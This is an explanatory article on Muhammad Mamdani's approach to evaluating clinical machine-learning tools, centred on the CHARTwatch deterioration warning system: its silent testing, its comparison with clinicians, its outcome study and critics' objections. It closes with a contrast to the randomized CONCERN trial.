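# Muhammad Mamdani on evaluating clinical AI before and after deployment

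## Mamdani's work and his case that accuracy is not enough

Muhammad Mamdani is a pharmacist and epidemiologist at the University of Toronto who has spent most of the past decade putting artificial intelligence into hospitals. The tools he works on mainly use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past patients' records and applies them to new patients. Such a program might estimate the chance that someone on a ward will need intensive care in the next two days. When Mamdani and his co-authors set out their views in 2021, researchers had published many such models but hospitals had adopted few. They attributed the gap partly to researchers' evaluations, which usually measure how accurately a model predicts but rarely whether patients fare better once staff have it.

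Mamdani trained in pharmacy at the University of Michigan, then took degrees in economics and public health. He is a former vice president of data science and advanced analytics at Unity Health Toronto, where he ran a team serving St. Michael's Hospital and two other sites. In a 2024 interview, 20Sense's *Dr. Muhammad Mamdani on AI as a Bridge to Better Care*, he said the team had put more than 50 innovations into practice since 2017. He is now Clinical Lead for AI at Ontario Health, the provincial health agency, and founding director of T-CAIREM, the University of Toronto's center for AI research and education in medicine. In June 2026 the university announced his joint tenured professorship in pharmacy and in laboratory medicine and pathobiology (LMP) (Bozec, Ali and Southon, 2026, *LMP and the Leslie Dan Faculty of Pharmacy announce the tenure appointment*). That October T-CAIREM released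 a free governance framework for hospitals, which Mamdani co-wrote. It covers AI tools from first assessment to retirement.

The fullest statement of Mamdani's position is a set of three linked papers in CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, which he and the physician Amol Verma discussed in a 2021 episode of CMAJ Podcasts, *Artificial intelligence in medicine*. *Implementing machine learning in medicine*, by Verma, Murray and colleagues including Mamdani, is a guide to building a tool and introducing it on a ward. *Problems in the deployment of machine-learned models in health care*, by Cohen, Cao and colleagues, covers what goes wrong when a model is used beyond the data it was trained on. *Evaluation of machine learning solutions in medicine* is by Tony Antoniou and Mamdani alone, so it comes closest to stating Mamdani's own views.

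### The five stages of evaluation

Antoniou and Mamdani begin with internal validation, which checks whether an algorithm predicts well on past data. Developers train it on most of a historical data set and test it on the rest. They measure discrimination, or how well the algorithm separates patients who had the event from those who did not, and calibration, or whether the predicted risks match the real ones. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred patients a 20% risk, about twenty of them have the event.

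Clinical validation tests whether the predictions hold up in the real setting, on data new to the algorithm. A team can compare them with clinicians' predictions or with a risk score already in use. It can also run the tool silently, hiding its output from staff, and compare the predictions with what happens to patients. Antoniou and Mamdani put this work ahead of more expensive studies because algorithms do not always match experts, and they note that it rarely needs a large data set. Validation is harder when clinicians disagree about the diagnosis, since the team then has no firm answer to score the algorithm against. In such cases, they suggest training the model on something observable, such as a laboratory value or a return to work.

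Clinical outcome evaluation tests whether patients benefit, which neither kind of validation can show. Antoniou and Mamdani want robust evidence on this before a tool spreads widely. Implementation research then examines whether staff take up the tool, how it changes their work and what gets in the way, using surveys, interviews and health records. Ideally, researchers report back during the rollout so that the team can still make changes. Post-implementation evaluation checks whether the tool keeps working as patients and practice change.

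Most published work stops at internal validation because a research group can do that with old records, while every later step needs a working hospital. Verma, Murray and colleagues list the requirements, including large real-time data sets, computing power and technical staff. Trials are also expensive, need large samples and carry the risk that staff who treat both groups will bring habits from one to the other. Antoniou and Mamdani borrow the phrase "artificial intelligence chasm" for the resulting gap between validated algorithms and clinical use.

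In the 20Sense interview, Mamdani says that AI research "often goes nowhere." He cites a review of about 400 articles on AI tools for the pandemic and says the reviewers found none that could be applied in the real world. This is an extreme example, because researchers built those tools in a hurry for a new disease.

The stages overlap. Antoniou and Mamdani want clinicians involved during internal validation, because only clinicians can judge how many false alarms ward staff will tolerate. Their example is CHARTwatch, the early warning system that Mamdani's team built at St. Michael's Hospital.

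### How CHARTwatch works

CHARTwatch predicts which patients on the general internal medicine ward will die or need intensive care. The team began work in 2017 and considered predicting sepsis, kidney injury or readmission, but chose deterioration after consulting the ward's physicians, hospital administrators and three patient and family advisers. The system went live in phases from August 2020 after a nine-month silent test.

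*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a script collects the list of current patients every hour, with their age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results, about 100 inputs. The software groups the readings into six-hour windows and trims extreme values, which is necessary because the training data included a body temperature of 6,932 °C. It fills gaps with the last known reading and records how long ago staff took each measurement. A regression model that can fit non-linear relationships then scores the window. A second regression combines that score with its change since the previous window and since the patient's baseline, to account for the trend as well as the current state. Two cut-offs sort patients into low, medium and high risk. The team also tried neural networks, but chose this simpler design because it performed about as well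 and needed less computing power.

Published descriptions of the inputs differ. In a 2026 profile of Mamdani in *Beyond the Algorithm*, Mouzenian gives 150 to 170 parameters and includes nursing notes, which Pou-Prom and colleagues say the team removed before launch. The profile may describe a later version.

When a patient becomes high risk, the system pages the medical team and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Doctors also see every patient's risk level in the software they use to hand over care. Charge nurses receive these risk levels by email twice a day and use them to assign experienced nurses to the sickest patients. The palliative care team gets a daily email naming patients newly at high risk. To spare staff repeated alarms, the system waits at least 48 hours before paging again about the same patient, and does so only if the patient's risk has dropped and risen again.

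A page also starts a care pathway, a set of agreed actions with time limits. Mamdani said in the 20Sense interview that the medical team has to see the patient within two hours. Nurses take vital signs every four hours, and doctors consider calling in the intensive care or palliative care teams, or talking with the patient about the goals of treatment.

### Sensitivity, positive predictive value and AUC

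The ward treats about 4,000 patients a year, and roughly 7% of them, or 280, die or go to intensive care. The team set a high-risk cut-off at which, on historical data, the model flagged 50% of the patients who had one of these outcomes (its sensitivity), and 30% of the patients it flagged went on to have one (its positive predictive value, or PPV). At those rates, the model flags about 467 patients a year, 140 correctly and 327 wrongly.

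| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 327 | 467 |
| Not flagged | 140 | 3,393 | 3,533 |
| Total | 280 | 3,720 | 4,000 |

The published cut-off gives 2.3 false alarms for every true one, slightly over the limit of two that clinicians had asked for, which requires a PPV of at least 33%. Pou-Prom and colleagues cite the same request but give a PPV target of 40%, or 1.5 false alarms per true one. They also chose the cut-off using a broader outcome, which included moves to palliative care and to a step-up unit for sicker patients. Over the first 19 months of live use, the PPV for death or intensive care was 25.7%, nearly three false alarms per true one, with a sensitivity of 56.5%. Some of those false alarms may be successes, since a patient who recovers after timely treatment counts against the PPV. The alert load was still light, with a median of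 two alerts a day on a service with about 84 patients.

A team can trade sensitivity against PPV by moving the cut-off. Lowering it catches more of the 280 but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Researchers often prefer to report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which does not depend on any cut-off. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing yields 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. In live use CHARTwatch had an AUC of 0.76, so it correctly ranked about three in four pairs of such patients.

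The AUC doesn't account for how rare the event is. In the example, the model wrongly flags 327 of 3,720 stable patients, or about 9%. If the same model discriminated exactly as well on a ward where only 2% of 4,000 patients deteriorated, it would catch 40 of 80 patients and raise about 344 false alarms, between eight and nine for each true one. The AUC would be the same, but the staff would probably stop answering their pagers. A 2015 methods paper, *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (the C-statistic is another name for the AUC), recommends sensitivity as the measure of a warning system's benefit and PPV as one measure of its burden.

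### From a good prediction to a better outcome

Even sensitivity and PPV measure only the model's performance. Doctors and nurses would have spotted some of those 140 patients without help, so the alert changes little for those patients. Verma, Murray and colleagues therefore advise teams to find out how well staff already perform and decide how large an improvement would justify the tool. By their reasoning, a highly accurate model that only matches clinical judgment is less useful than a modestly accurate one that clearly improves on it.

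In earlier studies that Verma and colleagues (2023) cite, physicians and nurses predicted death, critical illness and recovery in hospital with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.85. CHARTwatch's AUC of 0.76 falls within that range, so it is not evidence that the model predicts better than clinicians. Because the studies covered different patients and outcomes, a direct comparison is needed to judge the model against the staff of St. Michael's. Antoniou and Mamdani base their case on such a comparison at the hospital, in which the system had higher sensitivity than the clinicians.

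A model that is no better than clinicians on average can still help if it makes different mistakes, because the two together will catch patients that either would miss alone. Mamdani seemed to have something like this in mind when he told Healthy Debate (2021), a Canadian health magazine, that the algorithms had already picked up problems clinicians missed. Such anecdotes cannot show whether a model helps overall, because they leave out the patients whom clinicians caught and the model did not.

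Someone must also be able to act on the prediction. Healthy Debate reported that the developers first proposed a model of patients' risk at any point in their stay, but clinicians objected that a risk with no timeframe was of little use. They wanted warning of events likely within 24 to 48 hours, because much less notice would leave no time to intervene and they would not know how to respond to much more. Verma, Murray and colleagues add that the treatment or response to a prediction should ideally already have evidence behind it.

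Staff also have to use the tool. "If you don't do proper change management, nobody will use the tools," Mamdani says in the 20Sense interview. At St. Michael's, Pou-Prom and colleagues checked whether staff took vital signs as often as the pathway required after an alert. Staff did so for an average of 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by early 2022. These figures show that alerts usually led to closer observation, but not that patients benefited.

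How a tool should be judged depends on its purpose. Verma, Murray and colleagues distinguish tools that take over human effort from tools that address a clinical problem. Tools of the first kind can fairly be judged on time saved and quality of work, and a model that only matches a person may be worth having if it frees that person for something else. Mouzenian describes one such tool at St. Michael's, which assigns nurses to patients. It cut the time needed from three hours a day to under 15 minutes, and the error rate from over 20% to under 5%. CHARTwatch is of the second kind and has to improve patients' health, which is a harder test. Its team set out to reduce deaths on the ward by 10% within a year, and a later study linked the system to a 26% fall in unexpected deaths.

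Another of the team's algorithms identified people who inject drugs and were at high risk of death. Mouzenian puts its accuracy at over 80%. Patients the team interviewed were uneasy about a hospital flagging them without their consent and worried about the stigma of addiction. The hospital has never deployed the algorithm, and its effect on outcomes has not been tested.

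## Testing a tool silently before launch

A model that predicts well on old records can fail when a hospital connects it to live data. Old records are complete because staff have had time to file everything, but a live model can use only what has reached the database when it runs. *Preparing a Clinical Support Model for Silent Mode in General Internal Medicine* (Nestor, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in an early version of CHARTwatch. Resident doctors' notes might not reach the record until the end of the day, so the team preferred nurses' notes, which arrived more often. Silent testing shows whether a model works under these conditions before its mistakes can affect a patient.

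### How a silent test works

The team connects the model to the hospital's databases and runs it on the schedule planned for real use. The software stores the predictions where the staff treating the patients cannot see them, and care goes on as usual. Once patients have gone home, moved to intensive care or died, the team compares the predictions with what happened. It looks for the causes of any errors, corrects them and keeps testing before deciding whether to launch. In their 2021 guide, Mamdani and co-authors advise teams to show staff good results to help build trust, and to respond to poor results by refining the model or not launching it.

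Staff can know that a test is under way, as long as they don't see the predictions. During the CHARTwatch test, the developers met weekly with clinicians and hospital IT staff and held early training sessions to find out whether future users trusted the system.

Mamdani and co-authors say the length of a test should depend on how often the predicted event occurs, the kind of clinical practice, and the number and variety of the tool's users. Pou-Prom and colleagues add the accuracy the team wants, the number of clinical systems that feed the model, and any planned updates to those systems. They acknowledge that nobody has yet turned these factors into a rule for how long to test, and they call for research to develop one.

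How long a silent test needs to run depends partly on how common the event is. The ward at St. Michael's has about 280 deaths and intensive care transfers a year, so a four-month test would include about 93. If the model flags half of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 40% to 60%. Testing for nine months narrows the interval to about 43% to 57%. For an event one-tenth as common, four months would yield about nine cases and an interval from roughly 20% to 80%, which is too wide to be very useful. These rough estimates also assume that the model stays the same. If the team replaces it halfway through, only the later cases test the new version in live use.

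### What the CHARTwatch test found

The team began testing CHARTwatch on November 13, 2019, and planned to launch it in March 2020. The first version used medications, clinical orders and nursing notes as well as vital signs and laboratory results. To protect it against changes in the data, Nestor and colleagues had eight models vote, most of them restricted to one type of information, so that a sudden change in one type would cause errors in only a few. But during the test the team found that database connections were unreliable, and on December 20 it switched to a version without medications, orders or notes. Pou-Prom and colleagues say that this did not affect performance.

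The same update fixed an error in how the software handled sodium results. The laboratory's code for sodium was "NA", which the software interpreted as "not available", so it treated real results as missing. This kind of error is hard to notice because CHARTwatch fills gaps in the data and still produces a plausible risk score.

A third problem arose on November 26, when the hospital's laboratory introduced a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The new test reported results on a different scale, and the team took until December 24 to adjust the software. Checking against older records could not have revealed this problem, because they contained no results from the new test.

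COVID-19 then delayed the launch. The general medicine ward became the main ward for COVID-19 patients, other patients moved elsewhere in the hospital, and managers created new care teams. The software had to find the right patients in their new locations and send alerts to the right people. Pou-Prom and colleagues describe a four-month test extended by six months, but their timeline shows that it lasted a little over nine months, until two medical teams began receiving alerts on August 25, 2020. The 2021 guide also gives nine months.

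For much of that time, the hospital was testing models that it never launched. The team installed the final model on May 14, 2020, so that version ran silently for just over three months. The published results cover January 1 to May 30, so the final model was running live for only about the last two weeks of that period. For the earlier months, the team must have applied it afterwards to data that the live system had collected. The results therefore show how the model handled live data, but are weaker evidence of how reliably it ran from hour to hour.

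### Silent results and the missing pass mark

Pou-Prom and colleagues report results for death or intensive care, and for the broader outcome that they used to choose the cut-off.

| Silent-period result | Death or intensive care | Broader outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, any time in the stay | 0.786 | 0.735 |
| AUC, next 48 hours | 0.626 | 0.791 |
| PPV of high-risk alerts | 0.172 | 0.306 |
| Sensitivity of the high-risk group | 0.480 | 0.530 |

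The AUC of 0.786 is respectable, but clinicians had asked for warning of events in the next day or two, and the AUC for death or intensive care within 48 hours was only 0.626. Pou-Prom and colleagues do not explain why this figure is so much lower than the others, and they give no confidence intervals, so chance may account for some of the difference. The PPV of 0.172 means nearly five false alarms for every true one. On the broader outcome there were 2.3 false alarms for every true one, still above the clinicians' limit of two.

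Everyone who died or went to intensive care had at some point been rated medium or high risk, but about half were never rated above medium, and a medium rating does not page anyone.

Nestor and colleagues came closest to setting a pass mark. Before silent testing began, they decided that the model should have a PPV of at least 0.4. That was above the 0.33 implied by the clinicians' limit, which left a margin in case the model did worse on new patients. Subject to that minimum, they aimed to catch as many deteriorating patients as possible. On historical data from 902 stays, the early version had a PPV of 0.71, well above the minimum, and a sensitivity of 40%.

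That paper covers a different model and a somewhat different outcome, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the silent test. But the final model was also tuned for a PPV of 0.40 and reached only 0.306 on the outcome used for tuning, a shortfall larger than the safety margin. The hospital launched it anyway, and Pou-Prom and colleagues mention no minimum result required for launch. Launching below target can be reasonable, for example because there are few alerts and the response begins with a doctor seeing the patient. But without a threshold set in advance, the test served mainly to find faults, and it is hard to say what result would have stopped the launch.

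A silent test at another Toronto hospital, the Hospital for Sick Children, had a clearer result. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which ones will need surgery. The model's AUC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original data set. In the first silent trial, which covered 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

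The team suspected several causes. The new patients were younger than those in the training data, and a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main cause was the image files, which were processed JPEGs in the original data but PNGs in the trial. After the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. Because the team had used this data set to find the fix, the data could no longer serve as an independent test. Kwong and colleagues therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where it achieved an AUC of 0.91. CHARTwatch's published results don't include a separate silent trial after the last change.

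### Comparing the model with doctors and nurses

A silent test compares a model's predictions with outcomes, but it does not show whether the predictions add to what staff already know. The St. Michael's team studied this separately, before silent testing began. *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness* (Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2023) reports that a research assistant visited the ward on weekdays from April 30 to August 28, 2019, and asked attending physicians, senior residents and nurses which of their current patients were likely to die or need intensive care during their stay. The 172 clinicians made 3,374 predictions covering 960 hospital stays, 61 of which ended in death or included intensive care.

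The researchers randomly chose one clinician's prediction per stay, compared it with the model's highest risk score in the preceding 48 hours, and repeated this process 500 times. The model had a median AUC of 0.77 and the clinicians 0.64. Their F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and PPV and are high only when both are, were almost equal, at 0.32 for the model and 0.33 for the clinicians. The National Early Warning Score, a simple points system based mainly on vital signs, scored much lower, at 0.12.

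The AUC comparison favors the model because clinicians answered yes or no, while the model gave a graded score. A graded score can raise the AUC by ranking patients correctly even when they fall on the same side of the cut-off. If the model's score is also converted to a yes or no at its alarm threshold, the published figures imply an AUC of about 0.61, slightly below the clinicians'.

The more useful result concerns agreement. The table shows a typical draw, with the number of events worked out from the published percentages.

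| Who predicted deterioration | Patients | Died or went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and model | 11 | 7 |
| Model only | 23 | 8 |
| Clinician only | 54 | 14 |
| Neither | 872 | 32 |

Of the 61 patients who deteriorated, the clinicians caught about 21 and the model about 15. Together they caught 29, or close to half, with two false alarms for every true one. The model was better than clinicians at predicting intensive care, while physicians were better at predicting death. This supports the idea that a model can help by making different mistakes from clinicians, although each missed more than half of the patients.

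Antoniou and Mamdani wrote in 2021 that the system was more sensitive than clinicians, but in this comparison it was less sensitive, at about 25% against the clinicians' 33%. The earlier claim may be based on a different way of counting. When Verma and colleagues included the model's predictions from the entire stay, its sensitivity was 60%. That is closer to how a system running day and night would work, but it gives the model many more chances than a clinician who is asked once.

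The study used a neural network, but the hospital later launched a regression model, so the results do not show how well the launched version works. The study also left out nights and weekends, when fewer staff are on duty and a model might help most. Because clinicians never saw the predictions, Verma and colleagues could not tell whether seeing them would improve clinicians' judgment or make clinicians dependent on the software.

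### Reasons to hold back an accurate model

A tool can be unacceptable even if it predicts well. Patients objected to the hospital's model for identifying people who inject drugs and are at high risk of death, and a silent test would not have revealed their objections because they would not have known that the model had flagged them. The reported accuracy of over 80% is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because if fewer than one in five patients belong to the group, a model that flags nobody is right more than 80% of the time.

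Missing data about patients can be another reason to wait. Critics have objected that CHARTwatch lacks data on race, so the hospital cannot check whether it works equally well for different racial groups. The team checked for differences by age and sex and told staff that it found no bias, but acknowledged that it had little other social information. Because the hospital recorded housing status, Nestor and colleagues could also compare how the early version performed for homeless and housed patients, and they found broadly similar results. Leaving race out of a model does not make it fair, because staff may measure or record other inputs less completely for some groups.

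Mamdani answered the criticism by asking whether it is ethical to withhold a life-saving tool while waiting for "perfect data." The question has force if the tool does save lives, because some patients would then die during a delay. But when the hospital launched CHARTwatch, it could not know that the tool would save lives. Mamdani's argument is also weaker as a defense of leaving the data incomplete, because a hospital can start collecting data on race when it launches a tool, and then compare sensitivity and false alarms between groups.

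### What hidden predictions cannot show

A silent test is safe because nobody acts on the predictions, but for the same reason it cannot show whether patients would benefit from an alert. It also cannot show harm from using the tool, such as unnecessary transfers to intensive care, or staff who ignore a real emergency after too many false alarms. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 paper on developing and validating clinical AI, recommends that silent trials measure an outcome closely related to the one that matters. This makes the test more informative about the model, but still doesn't measure the effect of using it.

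Even false alarms can be hard to interpret. Nestor and colleagues examined the 12 patients whose alerts had been counted as false alarms. Some had been very ill, with sepsis or a breathing tube, and had recovered under ordinary care, so the model may have been right about the danger. Others had been recovering well, and their alerts were clearly false alarms.

A silent test can study more than the model. Kwong and colleagues timed staff and found that they could get a prediction in under a minute without training. They also surveyed families about the use of AI in their child's care. Families did not fully understand how doctors would use the model, and the team took this into account when designing the model's screen.

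An international group called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, wants silent trials to routinely examine the people who will use a tool and the work it will change, as well as its accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), a Nature Medicine paper with Mamdani among its 28 authors, sets out the group's case for local evaluation. The group is writing guidance for hospitals. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, argues in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that silent trials should eventually be mandatory.

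Current practice is far from that. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, Nature Health, 2026) searched for silent trials from 2015 to 2025, screened 891 articles and included 75. Researchers differed in what they called the method, why they used it and what they reported. Most studies reported technical measures such as AUC, sensitivity and PPV. Far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians found at the site where it was running, and those checks varied in thoroughness. CHARTwatch's published results from silent testing are also mostly technical, although the team met with staff and compared the predictions with real deaths and transfers.

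Many hospitals do not check their models locally. Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) found that 65% of US hospitals surveyed in 2023 used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. The share that test silently is probably lower, because a hospital can also check accuracy by running a model on old records. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate their models if they built their own, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

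## Measuring patient outcomes, with and without a randomized trial

After silent testing, the next step is to find out whether patients do better when staff have the tool. In their 2021 papers, Mamdani and his co-authors call the randomized controlled trial the gold standard. A trial assigns the tool at random, so any other differences between the groups, such as age, illness or things nobody recorded, should be due to chance. Mamdani and his co-authors also accept weaker designs where a trial is impractical, as a compromise between clinicians' need for timely evidence and the resources a trial takes.

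The obstacles they name include the cost and size of trials, long follow-up, and staff who carry habits from one group to the other. A doctor who learns from CHARTwatch's alerts to recheck patients whose breathing is getting faster will probably do the same for patients in the control group, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. A cluster RCT reduces this problem by randomizing whole wards or hospitals instead of individual patients. But it is harder to organize, and it needs more patients because those on the same ward share staff and routines, so each provides less independent information.

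### How many patients a trial needs

The CHARTwatch team considered an RCT and decided against it because of the numbers. About 6% of the ward's patients died, and the team hoped to cut deaths by a tenth, to 5.4%. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 0.06 and 0.054, the formula gives about 23,400 patients per group, or 47,000 in all. A ward that admits 4,000 patients a year would need nearly 12 years to recruit them, and by then the model and the treatments would have changed.

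The 2021 papers give lower totals. The implementation guide gives more than 30,000, while the companion paper on evaluation cites the guide but gives about 25,000. Neither shows its calculation. One ward would need more than six years to reach even the lower figure.

The number of patients required depends heavily on the size of the effect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall of 20% instead of 10% would require only about 11,100 patients, or less than three years of admissions. But a team that plans its trial around an optimistic estimate will probably miss a modest effect.

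### Designs without random assignment

Mamdani and co-authors list three alternatives to a randomized trial. A before-and-after study compares outcomes before and after the tool's launch. A matched cohort study pairs each patient treated with the tool with a similar patient treated without it. An interrupted time series tracks the outcome at regular intervals and tests whether its level or trend changes at launch.

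All three methods have to estimate what would have happened without the tool. A simple before-and-after study assumes that nothing else changed. Matching adjusts only for differences that the hospital recorded. A time series can account for a steady trend, but not for another event around the time of the launch. COVID-19 was such an event for CHARTwatch, and Mamdani and co-authors warned in 2021 that it would remain an important limitation of their planned evaluation.

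Some researchers require stronger evidence. In *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies relevant to nursing and excluded before-and-after comparisons without a control group, because these are not enough to show cause and effect. They accepted difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in a group that got the tool with the change over the same period in a group that did not.

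They also accepted regression discontinuity, a design that compares patients just above an alarm threshold with patients just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, but only those above the threshold trigger a response. Gallo and colleagues used this design in 2024 on four general medicine units, where a high score on the Epic Deterioration Index prompted a nurse and a physician to meet about the patient. Among 963 patients near the threshold, the alert reduced escalations in care by 10.4 percentage points.

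This design might have suited CHARTwatch, which also pages staff at a fixed cut-off. It compares patients treated in the same months, so the pandemic would have affected both groups. But the result applies only to patients near the cut-off. With about two alerts a day, the hospital would also have had few deaths to compare.

### What the 2024 study found

Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Mamdani, published the main evaluation of CHARTwatch in CMAJ. They compared patients admitted to the general medicine ward between November 2016 and June 2020 with those admitted between November 2020 and June 2022, when the system was fully running. The study covered 13,649 admissions to that ward and 8,470 to the cardiology, respirology and nephrology units, which did not have the system. The main outcome was non-palliative death, which news reports usually call unexpected or unanticipated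 death.

Patients in the two periods differed, so the team weighted them. It used each patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that they belonged to the later period, and gave the most weight to patients who could plausibly have belonged to either. This makes the groups similar on the characteristics used in the calculation, but not necessarily on others. The team also ran the model on the old records and on the comparison units' records to see which patients would have triggered an alert.

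| Patients | Non-palliative deaths before | Non-palliative deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the ward | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| All on the comparison units | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
| High-risk on the ward | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.46–1.02) |
| High-risk on the comparison units | 10.6% | 10.4% | 0.98 (0.60–1.59) |

The widely reported 26% fall in deaths comes from the relative risk of 0.74. That figure includes the effect of anything else that changed at the hospital between the two periods, so the comparison units matter. Deaths in those units, which did not use the tool, fell by 11%. That fall may be due to chance, but it may also mean that part of the ward's improvement would have happened without the tool.

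Dividing 0.74 by 0.89 gives a rough estimate of the tool's own effect, a relative risk of 0.83, with an interval of about 0.52 to 1.32 if the two groups are independent. The paper's difference-in-differences analysis, a better version of the same calculation, gives 0.79, with an interval of 0.50 to 1.24. This figure appears in the abstract as a "relative risk reduction", but it is a ratio, so it means a fall of 21%, not 79%. The best estimate is still that CHARTwatch reduced deaths, but the data are compatible with anything from a halving of deaths to a rise of about a quarter.

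Verma and colleagues report a significant decrease on the ward and no significant decrease on the comparison units. The difference-in-differences interval shows that the gap between these two changes could be due to chance, so the results do not establish that the tool caused the decrease on the ward.

The results for high-risk patients are somewhat encouraging. If the alerts save lives, the benefit should be concentrated among patients who trigger them. Mortality in this group fell by 3.2 percentage points on the ward and by only 0.2 points on the comparison units. Both intervals are compatible with no effect, but one would expect this pattern from a tool that works.

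The study was probably too small to be conclusive. Even a randomized trial would need about 22,800 patients, by the formula above, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.1% to 1.6%.

If CHARTwatch's notices to the palliative care team lead more dying patients to choose palliative care, non-palliative deaths will fall even if nobody lives longer. That may still be good care, but it is a different benefit from preventing deaths. Evaluators can tell the two apart by counting all deaths, palliative or not.

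### Critics and competing explanations

The Skeptics' Guide to Emergency Medicine (SGEM, 2024), a podcast that appraises medical studies, reviewed the paper a month after publication. It objected that "26% reduction" overstates an absolute difference of half a percentage point, which unmeasured differences between the patients could explain. It also calculated a fragility index of 7, meaning that the result would lose statistical significance if seven patients had had a different outcome.

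The point about unmeasured differences is stronger than the one about the fragility index. Half a percentage point is one death in 200 patients, which would be well worth preventing, but a difference that small could easily arise by accident, for example if slightly healthier patients came to the ward in the later period. The fragility index adds little because the upper end of the adjusted interval is already 1.00, the value for no effect.

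The SGEM also raised the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behavior because they know someone is observing them. Staff who knew that the hospital was evaluating a new system may have watched all their patients more closely. That closer attention could have helped patients even if the predictions had no value, and the benefit might fade as the novelty wore off.

The pandemic is the hardest problem to solve. The researchers left out patients with COVID-19 or influenza, but they could not remove its effects on staffing or on who came to the hospital with other illnesses. The comparison units only partly help, because difference-in-differences assumes that deaths on both sets of units would have changed in the same way without the tool, and the general medicine ward had become the hospital's main COVID-19 ward. The disruption could have raised or lowered deaths there, so the true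 effect of CHARTwatch may be larger or smaller than the estimate.

Four of the authors also have a possible financial interest, which they declared in the paper. Verma, Pou-Prom, Murray and Mamdani invented CHARTwatch, which the start-up Signal 1 later acquired, and they may receive minority stakes in the company. This is a good reason to want an evaluation by people who did not build the system, though it does not make the results wrong. The podcast's review was not fully independent either, because its guest, Michael Page, is director of AI commercialization at Unity Health. His job gave him more reason to praise the tool than to criticize it, but the review still concluded that an emergency department should want a multicenter randomized trial before relying on it.

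In their paper, Mamdani and his coauthors were careful to write that the system "was associated with" a lower risk of death. They called such systems promising and acknowledged that the study could not establish cause. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *CHARTwatch reduces risk of unanticipated death by 26%* (2024) presented the association as an effect. Mamdani has done much the same in interviews, saying that the tool is saving lives. He may be right, and the best estimate supports his claim, but the paper does not establish it.

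### A randomized trial of another warning system

A US trial shows that researchers can randomize this kind of tool. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested a system that looks for signs of concern in nurses' records. For example, a nurse who takes a patient's vital signs every two hours when the unit requires them every six has probably noticed something. The software updates its prediction every hour and shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, without interrupting staff with an alert. The hospitals kept their existing procedures for patients who were getting worse.

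The team randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals, half to the system and half to usual care. Each of the two health systems ran the trial for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022. The main analysis counted 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays in the intervention group and 265 in 27,869 stays in the usual-care group. After adjustment, the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.64, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.78. This interval clearly excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect, unlike the interval for CHARTwatch's controlled estimate.

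NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with the intervention and 0.95% with usual care, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. This is slightly too favorable, because 12 intensive care units were randomized to usual care and only nine to the intervention. Applying the adjusted ratio to the usual-care rate gives about one death prevented for every 300 patients. The reported effect on length of stay also looks too large. Rossetti and colleagues say that stays were 11.2% shorter, but both their adjusted ratio of 0.914 and the average stays they report imply 8.6%.

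Patients also moved between units, which is a more serious difficulty. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, so one patient could count toward both groups at different times. The analysis also stopped at a patient's first bad event, so someone who went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not as a death.

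This matters because the system increased unexpected transfers to intensive care by about 25%, which could have moved some deaths out of the count. A rough calculation suggests that these transfers do not explain the whole drop in deaths. At the usual-care rates, the intervention group would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths. It had 505 transfers and 181 deaths, which is about 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths. Even if every extra transfer had removed a death from the count, more than half of the difference would remain. The calculation assumes that the system did not also change which patients went to intensive care.

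Rossetti and colleagues argue, plausibly, that earlier transfer gives doctors a chance to prevent a death. But the extra transfers are also a burden, because a hospital needs room for these patients. In *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, Liu advises hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting such a system.

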